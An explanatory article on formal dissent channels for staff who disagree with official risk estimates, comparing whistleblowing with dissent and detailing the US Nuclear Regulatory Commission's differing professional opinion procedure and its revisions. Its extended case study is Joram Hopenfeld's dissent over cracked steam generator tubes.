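# Formal dissent channels for staff who disagree with official risk estimates

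## What a formal dissent channel is

A formal dissent channel is a written procedure that lets an organisation's staff record their disagreement with an official judgment and get a review and a reply. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), written for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares the channels of six US government agencies. It traces the first to the State Department during the Vietnam War, when the Secretary of State, William Rogers, found that he was not getting accurate information about events on the ground. Later channels often followed disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened its own in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and NASA added procedures after it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

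Staff sometimes use these channels to dispute ordinary policy, such as how to organise diplomacy in South Asia. A narrower class of disputes concerns the official risk estimate, the judgment of risk on which an organisation bases a decision. The estimate can be a number or a finding such as "low" or "threshold not reached". An employee may be convinced that the estimate is wrong even though everyone involved followed the rules. That employee has no wrongdoing to report and, without a dissent channel, may find that nobody is obliged to respond.

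The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants. Many of its decisions rest on risk judgments, some of which are numerical. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. NRC staff who disagree with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), which an independent panel reviews.

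Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Their own staff are the first to judge whether a model has reached one. The science behind these judgments is young, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation and that experts disagree on how likely the severe harms are.

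### How one estimate comes out of many

An official estimate often starts with staff from different specialities studying the same evidence and forming their own views. Someone combines those views, a manager approves the result, and it goes up the organization in a document whose readers mainly want to know whether to go ahead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a careful version of the early steps and applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss one another's answers and may revise them, and the researchers combine the second-round answers. The discussion lets all the experts hear one expert's argument, but the others may also persuade that expert to change their mind, for good reasons or bad.

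Suppose ten assessors estimate the chance that a plant has a serious accident in the coming year. Nine put it at 0.1% and one at 5%. The organisation could get the single figure it wants in three common ways. The last column gives the result if the dissenter had answered 50% instead.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | With a dissenter at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the ten answers in order | 0.1% | 0.1% |
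| Geometric mean | The tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together | About 0.15% | About 0.19% |
| Arithmetic mean | The sum of the ten answers divided by ten | 0.59% | 5.09% |

Suppose management will run the plant only when the figure is below 0.5%. With the same evidence and the same ten opinions, the plant runs if the figure is the median or the geometric mean, and stays shut if it is the arithmetic mean. With the median, no number the dissenter gave could have changed the outcome. Whether the dissenter affects the decision therefore depends on the formula, which somebody may have chosen years earlier for convenience.

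There are respectable arguments for each formula. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares ways of pooling probabilities from several language models, treats the arithmetic mean as the natural starting point and notes that the median is more robust to outliers. It also describes the case for the log-odds mean, a close relative of the geometric mean that also gives about 0.15% in the example. That case assumes that the assessors are well calibrated (about 5% of the events to which they give 5% happen) and that their judgments are independent given the truth. Nine colleagues who read the same test report and accepted the same assumption in it are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine separate findings. The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, which is that any single assessor who answers more than 4.1% can shut the plant, with or without good grounds.

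Averaging the estimates also discards the reasons behind them, which is the bigger loss. Suppose the dissenter answered 5% because the test on which all ten relied was run at the wrong temperature. If that is correct, the other nine should revise their answers too, and the right figure may be 5% or higher. If the dissenter has misread the test record, the right figure is probably 0.1%. The average of 0.59% is wrong in both cases. None of the ten believes it, and the average would be the same if they had all answered 0.59%. No formula can tell the two cases apart, because the estimates don't include the test temperature, so someone has to read the dissenter's argument and check the record.

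Keeping the full spread of estimates helps up to a point. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), on the risk of attacks on computer systems, pools experts' estimates as a mixture, which keeps their disagreement visible, though the model then passes a single conservative figure to its next stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also ends in a mixture, with equal weight for each expert. For the ten assessors, a mixture would show a cluster at 0.1% and a tenth of the weight at 5%. A decision-maker who saw this would know to ask about the 5% estimate, but would still need the dissenter to explain it.

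The same methodology paper reports a small test in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities with written rationales. The researchers had falsified three of the probabilities and changed the rationales to match, and the expert objected to all three. This is weak evidence, since there were only one reviewer and three planted errors, and the reviewer was checking other people's numbers from outside, without a manager waiting for the result. Still, this task is much closer than averaging to what reviewers in a dissent channel have to do.

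A minority view can also disappear before anyone collects it, because the tenth assessor may go along with the other nine and write down 0.2%. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisational incentives to favour people with less conservative safety assessments unless there are strong safeguards. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach recount a case from banking supervision. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review, which described employees who had seen problems but were afraid to contradict their superiors. In a 2013 survey, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up.

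Retaliation is harm that an employer or colleague inflicts on an employee for raising a concern. A chilling effect is reluctance to raise concerns because of what happened to others, or what people think happened to them. The NRC's rules for its DPO program (2023) count as retaliation an adverse personnel action that a manager takes, recommends or threatens. They use a broader term, reprisal, to include harassment and intimidation by colleagues. Under these rules, a chilling effect depends on what people reasonably perceive, so a policy change or a manager's failure to act can create one even if nobody has been harmed.

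### Three kinds of complaint

An engineer at an AI developer might object to the release of a new model for different reasons. The engineer might believe that the company broke the law, for instance by giving a regulator false test results. Or the company might have broken its own policy by skipping a test that its safety framework requires before release. Or the company might have run every test, followed every step and concluded that the model had not reached the danger threshold, but the engineer thinks that the tests were too easy and the conclusion is wrong.

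Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act, inside or outside the organisation. It is best suited to breaches of law. A noncompliance report, meaning a report that a company has broken its own safety policy, takes a similar form, even when the breach is legal. In both cases an investigator can use documents and interviews to check the conduct against a written rule. There is no such rule for checking whether a risk judgment is mistaken, so the investigator would have to redo the engineering, which few compliance offices could do.

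US federal practice reflects this difference. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, look for fraud, waste and rule violations, and Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that they can weigh in on policy disputes only in limited ways. A federal employee who discloses a bad policy gets whistleblower protection only by showing that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people", which Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call a very high bar. The assessor who said 5% would struggle to show this, because nine presumably reasonable colleagues disagreed.

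Whistleblower law sometimes covers danger as well as wrongdoing, and this is where it comes closest to covering the engineer who thinks poorly of the tests. US law protects employees of federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would help much with advanced AI, because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to determine in advance and experts assess them so differently. In the 2024 right-to-warn letter, prompted by gaps of this sort, current and former employees of AI companies argued that whistleblower law covers too little. A looser standard would protect more people, but it would not by itself get them an answer, since an employer barred from dismissing employees could still ignore their arguments.

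A formal dissent channel handles disagreements that do not involve alleged wrongdoing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, does not accept allegations of fraud, misconduct or reprisal as differing professional opinions (DPOs). It directs them to its inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. Employees who file a DPO keep the right to take safety concerns to those offices or to Congress.

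Disagreements over judgment can be hard to separate from reports of noncompliance in practice. An engineer who thinks the tests are too easy may also argue that the safety framework called for harder ones, which turns the disagreement into a noncompliance report. If an organization investigates only noncompliance reports, staff have a strong incentive to frame their disagreements that way, and the concerns of those who can't honestly do so go uninvestigated.

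### How channels differ

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach distinguish channels that only report dissent from channels that resolve it. The State Department's channel is the first kind. It brings a dissenting view to senior officials past the layers that might filter it out, but they have little obligation to investigate. According to the diplomats' professional association, a 2013 message from the diplomat David Holmes about confused lines of authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan prompted a reassessment by department leaders. Such successes appear to be rare, and one former diplomat, Elizabeth Shackelford, has compared the channel to a shredder. The NRC and NASA run resolution channels, which are meant to reach a conclusion on the disputed point. These exist mostly where the disagreements are technical. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the same type for a government AI project, arguing that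 the most consequential dissents there would probably concern unsafe model development.

Resolving a dissent takes more work. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says open debate makes decisions more rigorous but complains that the agency has been slow to resolve disputes, many of which he thinks matter little for safety. How much work a channel takes, and how much a dissenter can expect from it, depends on eight features.

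Channels differ in who may file. Some agencies accept dissents only from their own employees. The US Department of Energy (DOE) also accepts them from the staff of contractors and subcontractors, but only on technical issues that could significantly affect the environment, safety or health. Where outside specialists do the testing, a channel open only to employees excludes some of the people who know the evidence best.

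Timing matters at least as much, because managers can change a pending decision more easily than they can publicly reverse one they have already made. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff can file a non-concurrence against a draft document or a differing professional opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has already adopted. An organisation that offers only the later route lets decisions take effect before disagreements about them are resolved.

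It also matters who reviews the dissent. If the nine assessors who said 0.1% also judge the tenth's objection, they will probably reject it. Reviewers need distance from the original judgment and enough expertise to follow the argument, and in a small specialised field few people have both. A formal channel also requires reviewers to reply in writing with reasons, so someone has to say whether the test really took place at the wrong temperature, and people can later compare the reply with what happened. A right of appeal lets the dissenter point out that the reply missed the argument. Some channels have no appeal, and the NRC offers one to its employees but not to contractors.

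Anonymity protects the dissenter but makes the review harder, because reviewers usually have questions for the author of a technical argument. One compromise is to have a manager act as a surrogate, who files the dissent and passes messages between the author and the reviewers, so that only the surrogate knows the author's name. Colleagues can still identify the author if, for example, one person in a group of ten has argued for a risk estimate of 5% at every meeting.

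The agencies that Van Schooten and Schwellenbach examined vary widely in how much they publish. Some are fairly open about the dissents they receive, and others release almost nothing. Without publication, outsiders cannot tell whether a channel rejects only weak arguments or all of them. But a case file about a reactor or an AI model may hold information that would help an attacker, and a dissenter may prefer that outsiders not read it.

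The remaining feature is protection from retaliation. An organisation can forbid retaliation in its own rules, as the NRC does, but employees may reasonably ask who enforces the rule when their manager breaks it. Many federal employees told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that they feared reprisal for using a dissent channel, although some who had used one reported none. The two also asked the Office of Special Counsel whether the whistleblower statutes protect a federal employee who files a dissent, and the office replied that the question was untested.

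## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a differing professional opinion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission circulated a draft of its dissent program for comment before opening the program in 1980. The draft, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, gave employees a duty as well as a right to state their best professional judgment on any matter related to the agency's mission. Managers were to evaluate each opinion on its merits and pursue it until they resolved it. The agency would then publish the employee's statement with its final response.

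The draft let individual offices develop their own procedures, but the NRC now has one detailed procedure for differing professional opinions (DPOs), Management Directive 10.159. The agency revised it extensively after a 2000 audit by its inspector general and a review panel that finished in 2002, and issued further versions in 2015 and July 2023. The 2023 version consists of a directive that assigns responsibilities and a handbook that sets out the steps from the first form to the last appeal. In March 2026 the agency cut its time goal for a decision by more than four-fifths.

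### Choosing a route

Suppose the assessor who put the chance of an accident at 5% is an NRC engineer, and the agency prefers 0.1%. The NRC expects the engineer to talk to a supervisor first. These informal discussions have no deadline and require no written record. If they don't resolve the disagreement, the engineer's options depend mostly on whether the 0.1% figure is still in a draft.

The engineer can use the open door policy at either stage. Under the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), any employee can raise any work-related issue, orally or in writing, with any manager up to the NRC's chairman, without a supervisor's permission. The manager should try to understand the concern, answer questions and help resolve it as far as practical, but does not have to reply in writing or ask anyone independent to review it.

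Draft NRC documents go through a round of sign-offs called concurrence. Management Directive 10.158 (NRC, 2020) sets out how an employee can refuse to sign, which is called non-concurrence. The employee fills in a form with reasons and proposed alternatives. A senior manager above the person who will sign the document oversees the review and picks a coordinator, who evaluates the objection in writing if the employee asks for that.

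The completed form then goes to everyone on the sign-off list, and those who have already agreed to the draft can withdraw their agreement. The nine colleagues who said 0.1% would therefore get to read the tenth's argument about the test temperature. This route's weakness is that it has no independent panel, and the manager who oversees the review belongs to the same line of management as the document's signer. If the employee eventually agrees with the draft, the official copy does not mention the dispute, though the agency keeps the form.

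An engineer who disagrees with a document the agency has already issued needs to file a differing professional opinion (DPO). An employee who tried non-concurrence without success can raise the same concerns in a DPO.

| | Open door policy | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any work-related issue | A draft in the sign-off process | An established agency position |
| Who may use it | Employees | Employees who wrote, contributed to or review the draft, or are on its sign-off list | Employees and contractors |
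| Who reviews | The manager whom the employee approaches | A coordinator and a senior manager above the signer | An independent panel, then a senior manager |
| Written reply | Not required | If the employee asks for one | Always |
| Next step | Either of the other two | A DPO, once the document is out | An appeal, for employees only |

### Filing and screening

Any NRC employee, including a manager, can file a DPO, except commissioners and certain staff in confidential or policymaking posts. The staff of contractors and subcontractors can also file one if the disagreement concerns their work for the agency. Several people can file together. A lawyer who represents the agency in a case cannot use a DPO to dispute the agency's position in that case.

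An established position must appear in a signed and dated memorandum, letter, paper or similar official record. It can concern technical, legal or policy matters, or the agency's administration if that relates to its mission. A signed safety evaluation that relies on the 0.1% figure would qualify, but a manager's remark in a meeting that the risk is negligible would not, even if people act on it.

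The NRC's definition of a differing professional opinion (DPO) used to include more about the dissenter's state of mind. In 2015 the agency described a DPO as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" and wanted staff to be able to express one in good faith. The 2023 version drops both phrases, and under it a panel should not consider the submitter's qualifications or possible motives. That seems right for a technical dispute, since an engineer who holds a grudge can still be right about the temperature of a test.

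The engineer fills in NRC Form 680 with a summary of the existing position and where to find it, their own view, the consequences if the agency does not adopt that view, and some alternatives. The engineer also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low, lists the people who have already discussed it, and describes the expertise a reviewer would need. Employees can do all this during working hours. Under the directive, supervisors must make time available, but employees have to agree on the amount with their immediate supervisor, even if that supervisor dislikes the filing.

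The form goes to the Differing Views Program Manager, who screens it with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They can reject it if the position is still under review, if the matter belongs in another process such as a personnel grievance, or if the agency has already considered the same issue from the same person and there is no significant new information. The program manager must explain a refusal to the submitter and suggest other routes. The NRC's 2023 handbook provides no appeal against a refusal at this stage, although the non-concurrence rules allow an appeal to the director of the Office of Enforcement.

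The 2023 revision added rapid resolution, which the agency already had for non-concurrences. The program manager brings the submitter together with the official who will decide the case to try to settle it informally. If they agree on a way forward, the submitter withdraws the filing and the case closes. Otherwise the formal review continues. The revision also introduced a "Tiger Team", a list of experts from across the agency who can advise quickly on whether an issue has been raised before, how much it matters for safety and who might sit on a panel.

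The agency posts closed DPO cases on the program's internal website, but it keeps the files of withdrawn DPOs for internal use and does not post them. Some disputes that were resolved quickly are therefore missing from the site. An employee who reads the posted cases to judge whether filing is worthwhile will see too large a share of disputes that nobody could settle.

### The panel

The program manager sets up the panel in coordination with the director of the Office of Enforcement, the submitter and the decision-maker. The decision-maker is normally the head of the office or region that produced the contested document or, since 2023, a deputy. A panel normally has three members. The submitter can list candidates in order of preference, and one member should come from that list. If the decision-maker already fully agrees with the submitter, the agency can skip the panel.

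The panel chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one handling the case. The submitter's immediate supervisor and that supervisor's supervisor cannot chair the panel. Other members should have no authority over the submitter. Where possible, the panel should also exclude anyone who helped form the contested position or has a conflict of interest. This may not be possible in a narrow speciality, but the panel can consult experts elsewhere, for example at the national laboratories.

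The panel meets the engineer and then sends them a short summary of the issues for comment and agreement. If the engineer does not answer within ten business days, the panel can proceed on its own understanding of the filing. The summary sets the scope of the review and of any appeal. If the engineer complained only about the test temperature and the panel then finds that the sensors were also faulty, it cannot add the sensors to the case unless the decision-maker and the director of the Office of Enforcement approve. It can report the sensor fault to the responsible office in a separate memorandum, or the engineer can file another DPO.

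The fixed scope keeps reviews to a manageable size and makes it harder for a panel to answer an easier question than the one the engineer asked. But it also requires the engineer to define the dispute clearly before anyone has searched the records. The panel then searches them, interviews whoever it needs to, and writes a report detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. The engineer should get a copy.

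### The decision and the appeal

The panel only advises the decision-maker, who considers its report along with any other relevant information, can ask for an addendum if the report is unclear or incomplete, and can reject its conclusions. The NRC suggests, but does not require, that the decision-maker meet the submitter before deciding. The submitter then receives a memorandum with the decision, the reasons for it and any follow-up actions.

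The weakest point in the procedure, at least on paper, is that the head of the office that made the original judgment decides whether to accept the panel's findings. At this stage the panel, three people who ideally had no part in that judgment, can only give independent advice. One argument for this arrangement is that the head of the office has the authority to change the document and will often have to carry out the change. The head must also give written reasons for the decision, which the submitter can compare with the panel's report.

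If the decision calls for more work, such as a new test, the decision-maker assigns it in a separate memorandum and the responsible office sets a completion date. That office must update the submitter on its progress, and if it misses the date, it must explain why and set a new one. The director of the Office of Enforcement can report serious or repeated delays to the agency's senior leadership. The handbook sets no maximum time for follow-up work.

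An employee who is not satisfied with the decision can appeal on Form 690. The appeal should focus on the decision's technical flaws. The original decision-maker responds with a statement of views, and the file goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. If the office concerned reports directly to the Commission, the commissioners who head the agency, the appeal goes to them instead. The executive director or the Commission can review the appeal in whatever way seems appropriate and does not have to convene a new panel.

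The 2023 handbook sets a time goal for each step:

| Step | Who acts | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager, director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Program manager, submitter, decision-maker | 10 |
| Choice of panel | Program manager, with the others involved | 10 |
| Panel report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region, or a deputy | 30 |
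| **Filing to decision** | | **135** |
| Filing of an appeal | Employee | 15 |
| Screening of the appeal | Program manager, director of the Office of Enforcement | 5 |
| Statement of views | Original decision-maker | 10 |
| Appeal decision | Executive director for operations or Commission | 60 |
| **Appeal to final decision** | | **77** |

The goal for a decision is a little over six months, up from 120 days in the 2015 version. An employee who takes the full 15 days to prepare an appeal would wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, for a final answer. These are goals, and the agency can extend them. The handbook warns against putting the schedule ahead of safety significance and complexity.

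### Confidentiality and publication

The engineer can file confidentially but not anonymously. To file confidentially, the engineer gives an unsigned form to the program manager or any other manager who agrees to act as a surrogate. The agency promises reasonable efforts to protect the engineer's identity but warns that these efforts may fail, partly because anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The program does not cover anonymous filings, but the agency may refer them to investigators or to the staff who handle allegations.

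While a case is open, only people with a need to know should see the filing and the panel's report. The engineer can still discuss the dispute with colleagues and, after coordinating with management, explain it at a public meeting of an agency standing committee, such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Those present should make clear that the view is a staff member's opinion and that management has not reached a final decision.

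When the case closes, the agency assembles a file that contains the filing, the panel report, the decision and any appeal, and keeps it for 30 years. The original draft would have made every dissent public along with the agency's answer. Under the 2023 rules, the submitter can ask for public release, with or without their name, and management decides whether release is appropriate. The official who ruled on the opinion, even if they rejected it, has final responsibility for which parts are released, with advice from the agency's lawyers where necessary. A records request can also compel disclosure.

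The commissioners are better placed than the public to learn about a differing professional opinion (DPO), because staff who send the Commission a document that is the subject of a DPO must enclose the case file. However, the official who signs the document can choose not to mention the DPO in the text, so a commissioner might have to find it among the enclosures.

### Whether a filing halts the decision

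A differing professional opinion (DPO) does not suspend the decision it contests. The 2023 handbook does not provide for a stay, so a plant that the agency has allowed to run based on the 0.1% figure can keep running while a panel considers whether the right figure is 5%. The engineer must also keep doing assigned work that depends on the disputed position.

The program manager alerts senior officials when a filing appears to involve an immediate danger to public health and safety or may bear directly on a decision pending before the Commission. Those officials can act without waiting for the panel. This is only a partial safeguard for urgent cases, because the officials would have to accept within days that the danger might be as great as the engineer claims, which is usually what the dispute is about.

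Non-concurrence gives an employee more influence over timing than a differing professional opinion (DPO) does, because the signer normally has to wait until the review is complete. The signer can sign earlier only in rare circumstances, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Managers should not hold the employee accountable for the delay. An engineer who sees the problem in time is therefore better off objecting to the draft. Contractors cannot file a non-concurrence, and employees who had no part in the document need a manager's permission to file one. Someone who discovers the wrong test temperature a year after the agency signed the evaluation can get a formal review only through a DPO.

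The executive director or the Commission makes the final decision on a differing professional opinion (DPO), and a dissenter who loses can only take the concern outside the program. Managers must not hold a DPO against anyone in a performance appraisal, but they can pursue unrelated personnel actions. The handbook lists a whistleblower complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 as one possible response to reprisal.

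### The 2026 revision

On 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced a revised version of its whole DPO program. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had directed it to keep a differing opinion's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to the opinion's safety significance. President Trump had also ordered a broad reform of the agency in May 2025. His order directs the agency to cap licensing decisions at 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for renewals, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Supporters of the industry also took an interest in the dissent process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) came out of a workshop with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, where one of the four sessions covered DPOs and the sign-off process.

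Nuclear News reports that the agency now aims to finish a differing professional opinion (DPO) in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59. Licensing deadlines explain the new target for non-concurrences better than the one for DPOs, because a non-concurrence of 59 business days would use up nearly a quarter of the year allowed for a licence renewal. A DPO starts after the agency has adopted its position and does not delay it, so a slow DPO mainly takes up staff time and leaves the dissenter waiting.

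Reviewers will now work only on the dissent until they finish, instead of handling it on top of their normal jobs, which accounts for part of the time saved. If a panel spent most of its 75 days on other duties, the agency can shorten the wait considerably without shortening the review. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both involved non-concurrences, which had no independent panel under the 2020 rules, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a panel can examine a difficult DPO.

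Under the 2023 process, screening could take ten business days, and the submitter had ten more to respond to the summary of issues. At those lengths, the new limit would leave one day for the review, the report and the decision, so the agency must have shortened or dropped some steps. Nuclear News reports the new targets but not whether the process still includes the panel, the submitter's nominee on it or the right of appeal. The officials involved may be changing too, because in February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation that would combine licensing and inspection within three new business lines. It hoped to complete this by the end of September.

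The agency has also introduced a screening tool that ranks each dissent by its safety significance and gives more resources to those that rank higher. This is a problem for an employee who thinks the official risk estimate is wrong, though it makes sense for many other disputes. The engineer's filing may look minor and get a quick review if the screeners use the official 0.1%, but it will get a thorough one if they use the engineer's 5%. They cannot know which figure is right before the review. A sensible rule would be to rank each filing by how serious the problem would be if the submitter were correct, with some check on implausible claims. Mike King, the executive director for operations, says the changes will not make reviews less thorough, but for disputes over risk estimates that will depend a good deal on which figure the screeners use.

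## Two dissents over reactor risk: steam generator tubes and Diablo Canyon

Joram Hopenfeld and Michael Peck, both employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) arguing that the agency was letting reactors run without an adequate safety case. In the 1990s, Hopenfeld, an engineer in the research office, disputed the agency's view of cracked steam generator tubes. In 2013, Peck, an inspector, objected to how the agency had handled new findings about earthquake faults near the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Each made one claim about how large the danger was and another about what reactor licences required.

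### The tubes and the rule for plugging them

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps send hot water from the core through thousands of thin metal tubes inside the steam generators. Heat passes through the tube walls and boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. The tubes are also a safety barrier, making up more than half the surface that holds in the reactor's high-pressure water, according to the NRC's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, the 2001 report on Hopenfeld's dissent. If a pipe breaks elsewhere in the reactor circuit, the containment building catches the radioactive water, but water that leaks through a tube enters the steam pipes, which lead out of the building.

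Plant licences required owners to plug or repair any tube that had lost more than 40% of its wall thickness. That limit suited the early reactors, where corrosion thinned the walls fairly evenly. By the early 1990s the main problem was cracking, often on the outside of the tubes where they pass through steel support plates. Inspectors search for cracks with an electrical probe that gives a voltage signal when it passes a flaw. The probe finds most of the larger cracks but measures their depth poorly.

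Inspectors found this kind of cracking at the Trojan plant in Oregon in 1991 and later at many other plants. The NRC's *Issue 163*, the agency's record of the safety issue that followed, explains why the owners wanted a new rule. They could not measure how deep a crack was, so they had to assume that every crack they detected was over the limit. Some plants would have had to plug thousands of tubes, and a steam generator might have reached the end of its life before a replacement was ready.

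The NRC let the Trojan plant use a voltage limit in 1992 and issued general guidance in August 1995. Owners could leave a tube in service if its signal was below 1 volt, or 2 volts for a slightly wider type of tube. The staff accepted that some tubes with deep cracks would stay in service. The agency eventually approved the method for 27 reactors.

The engineering case for this was good. A cracked tube is stronger than one that corrosion has thinned to the same depth all round, and laboratory tests on tubes from working plants confirmed this. Some of the tested tubes had cracks through the wall in places and still met the original safety margins. Owners also had to show that the chance of any such tube bursting if a main steam pipe broke was below 1%. Others had proposed limits as high as 20 volts, so the staff's figures left a wide margin.

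### How Hopenfeld got a higher figure

Hopenfeld worried that a main steam pipe would break outside the containment building. The pressure around the tubes would drop suddenly, and reactor water would leak through the cracks and out of the broken pipe. When a pipe breaks inside containment, water collects at the bottom of the building and pumps return it to the core, but water that escaped through the steam pipe would be lost. The emergency pumps would keep drawing on a storage tank, and the core would melt if the tank emptied before the operators had cooled the reactor enough to use its normal shutdown cooling. Radioactive material would then have an open path to the outside, which engineers call containment bypass.

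In *Differing Professional Opinion Regarding Voltage-Based Interim Repair Criteria for Steam Generator Tubes* (July 1994), Hopenfeld put the frequency of core melt under the new rule at 3.4×10⁻⁴ a year, or about once in 2,900 years. A draft NRC report had put it at 6.3×10⁻⁷, or about once in 1.6 million years. Hopenfeld's figure, which came from a 1992 memo by the agency's own research office, was more than 500 times the draft report's and more than three times the one-in-10,000-years limit for large meltdowns in a reactor design.

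He also distrusted the data, because most of it came from Westinghouse, which had made the steam generators. He said the company was being sued over them and would benefit from a lenient rule. He wanted an independent technical review and thought the owners should replace the affected steam generators.

By 2000 the two sides had set out their estimates in a form that makes the disagreement easier to locate:

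| | NRC staff | Hopenfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that operators fail after a steam pipe breaks | 0.001 | About 1 |
| Containment bypass after a steam pipe break, per year | 7×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that operators fail after a tube ruptures | 0.001 | About 0.1 |
| Containment bypass after a tube rupture, per year | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁴ |

Hopenfeld's risk estimate was higher than the NRC staff's because he expected more damage after a steam pipe broke. He expected breaks no more often than the staff did. He assumed one in 10,000 years, while the staff's own risk studies put the rate at 6.8 in 10,000 years for one type of plant. The staff usually expected a leak of less than 100 gallons a minute, which would give operators many hours to respond. Hopenfeld thought the leak could be more than ten times larger than the staff's methods predicted, because the violent loss of pressure would shake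 the tubes, open existing cracks and damage many tubes at once.

The number of broken tubes determines how much time the operators have to respond. One study for the agency found that with 15 broken tubes, they would have 66 minutes to complete a task that takes about 40, and it put their chance of failure at 0.2. The estimate of the operators' reliability therefore depended on predicting how metal would behave in an accident that had never happened at an operating plant.

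Experience with smaller leaks supported the staff's position. In ten tube ruptures, operators had taken an average of 61 minutes to diagnose the problem, lower the pressure and cut back the emergency water. None of these accidents damaged the core, and little radioactivity escaped. Operators following the written procedures would also cool the reactor even if they never identified the leaking tube. A bigger leak is easier to notice, and when four to ten tubes break, the reactor loses pressure without operator action.

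Hopenfeld replied that none of those events had involved a broken steam pipe. Robert Spence, an NRC engineer who supported him, had been at an unfueled reactor in the early 1970s when it suddenly lost pressure. He described sonic booms and vibrations so violent that people in the control room had trouble talking. Simulators could not reproduce these conditions well, so good training results were weak evidence of how a crew would cope.

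### Nine years to a review

Hopenfeld first raised the matter in December 1991 (NRC documents differ on whether it was the 3rd or the 23rd) by filing a differing professional view, which at the time was the step before a DPO and went to the head of an office. In June 1992 the agency opened a generic safety issue, its process for problems that may affect many plants. By Hopenfeld's account, the head of the research office had still not sent him a report 30 months after he filed. He submitted a DPO on 13 July 1994. The dispute was still open when the agency issued the voltage guidance about a year later.

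In December 1998 William Travers, the executive director for operations, proposed a new process in which the agency would publish the main papers for comment, the staff would settle their position, and a panel would take up any remaining issues. The staff planned to include one of Hopenfeld's memos among the published papers (NRC, 1998). After receiving the staff's position, Hopenfeld (1999) replied in *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues* that it had not resolved any of his points to his satisfaction.

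Travers then could not find NRC staff who were both suitable for a panel and acceptable to Hopenfeld. On 20 July 2000 he asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing committee of experts who advise the NRC but are not on its staff, to do the job. It formed a subcommittee of four members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three consultants. The subcommittee questioned Hopenfeld, Spence and the staff in October. The full committee endorsed the subcommittee's findings on 1 February 2001, as recorded in the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity* (2001). That was a little over nine years after Hopenfeld's first filing.

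The reviewers were independent of the NRC staff, but the advisory committee had already written to the agency about the voltage rule in 1994 and 1995, and about Hopenfeld's dissent in 1997. Thomas Kress, a subcommittee member, had signed the 1994 and 1995 letters as the committee's chairman. Hopenfeld raised concerns about these earlier positions, and the committee promised to revisit those positions and limit their influence.

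### What the advisory committee upheld and rejected

The subcommittee concluded that the voltage rule, together with the monitoring that owners had agreed to do, could adequately protect the public. It considered the 1-volt and 2-volt limits conservative and called for no immediate regulatory action. Hopenfeld therefore lost on the overall conclusion, but he did much better on the analysis behind it, because the subcommittee found that the staff could not properly support several parts of their case.

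The NRC drew up an action plan in response, and its staff worked through it over the following years. The table gives the subcommittee's view of Hopenfeld's main points and what happened to them later.

| Hopenfeld's point | Subcommittee's finding in 2001 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of pressure could damage many tubes | Worth investigating; the staff did not contest it | Staff found that the forces were low; the committee agreed |
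| Support plates could move and open cracks | Plausible; the staff had no analysis to refute it | Staff found no added leaks or ruptures; the committee agreed |
| Jets from one tube could cut through others | Unlikely, but the staff should finish the tests | Tests supported the staff |
| Escaping water could unplug blocked cracks | Rejected | No further work |
| Laboratory burst tests do not represent real tubes | Rejected | No further work |
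| Crack growth is too irregular to predict reliably | Largely correct, but a cautious upper limit is possible | Staff compare predictions with inspection results |
| Voltage is a poor guide to leakage | Correct for the wider tubes, less so for the narrower ones | Staff kept using it; the committee still objected |
| Operators are much likelier to fail than the staff assume | Staff figure reasonable for one broken tube, too low for many | Staff found no reason to expect more multiple failures |
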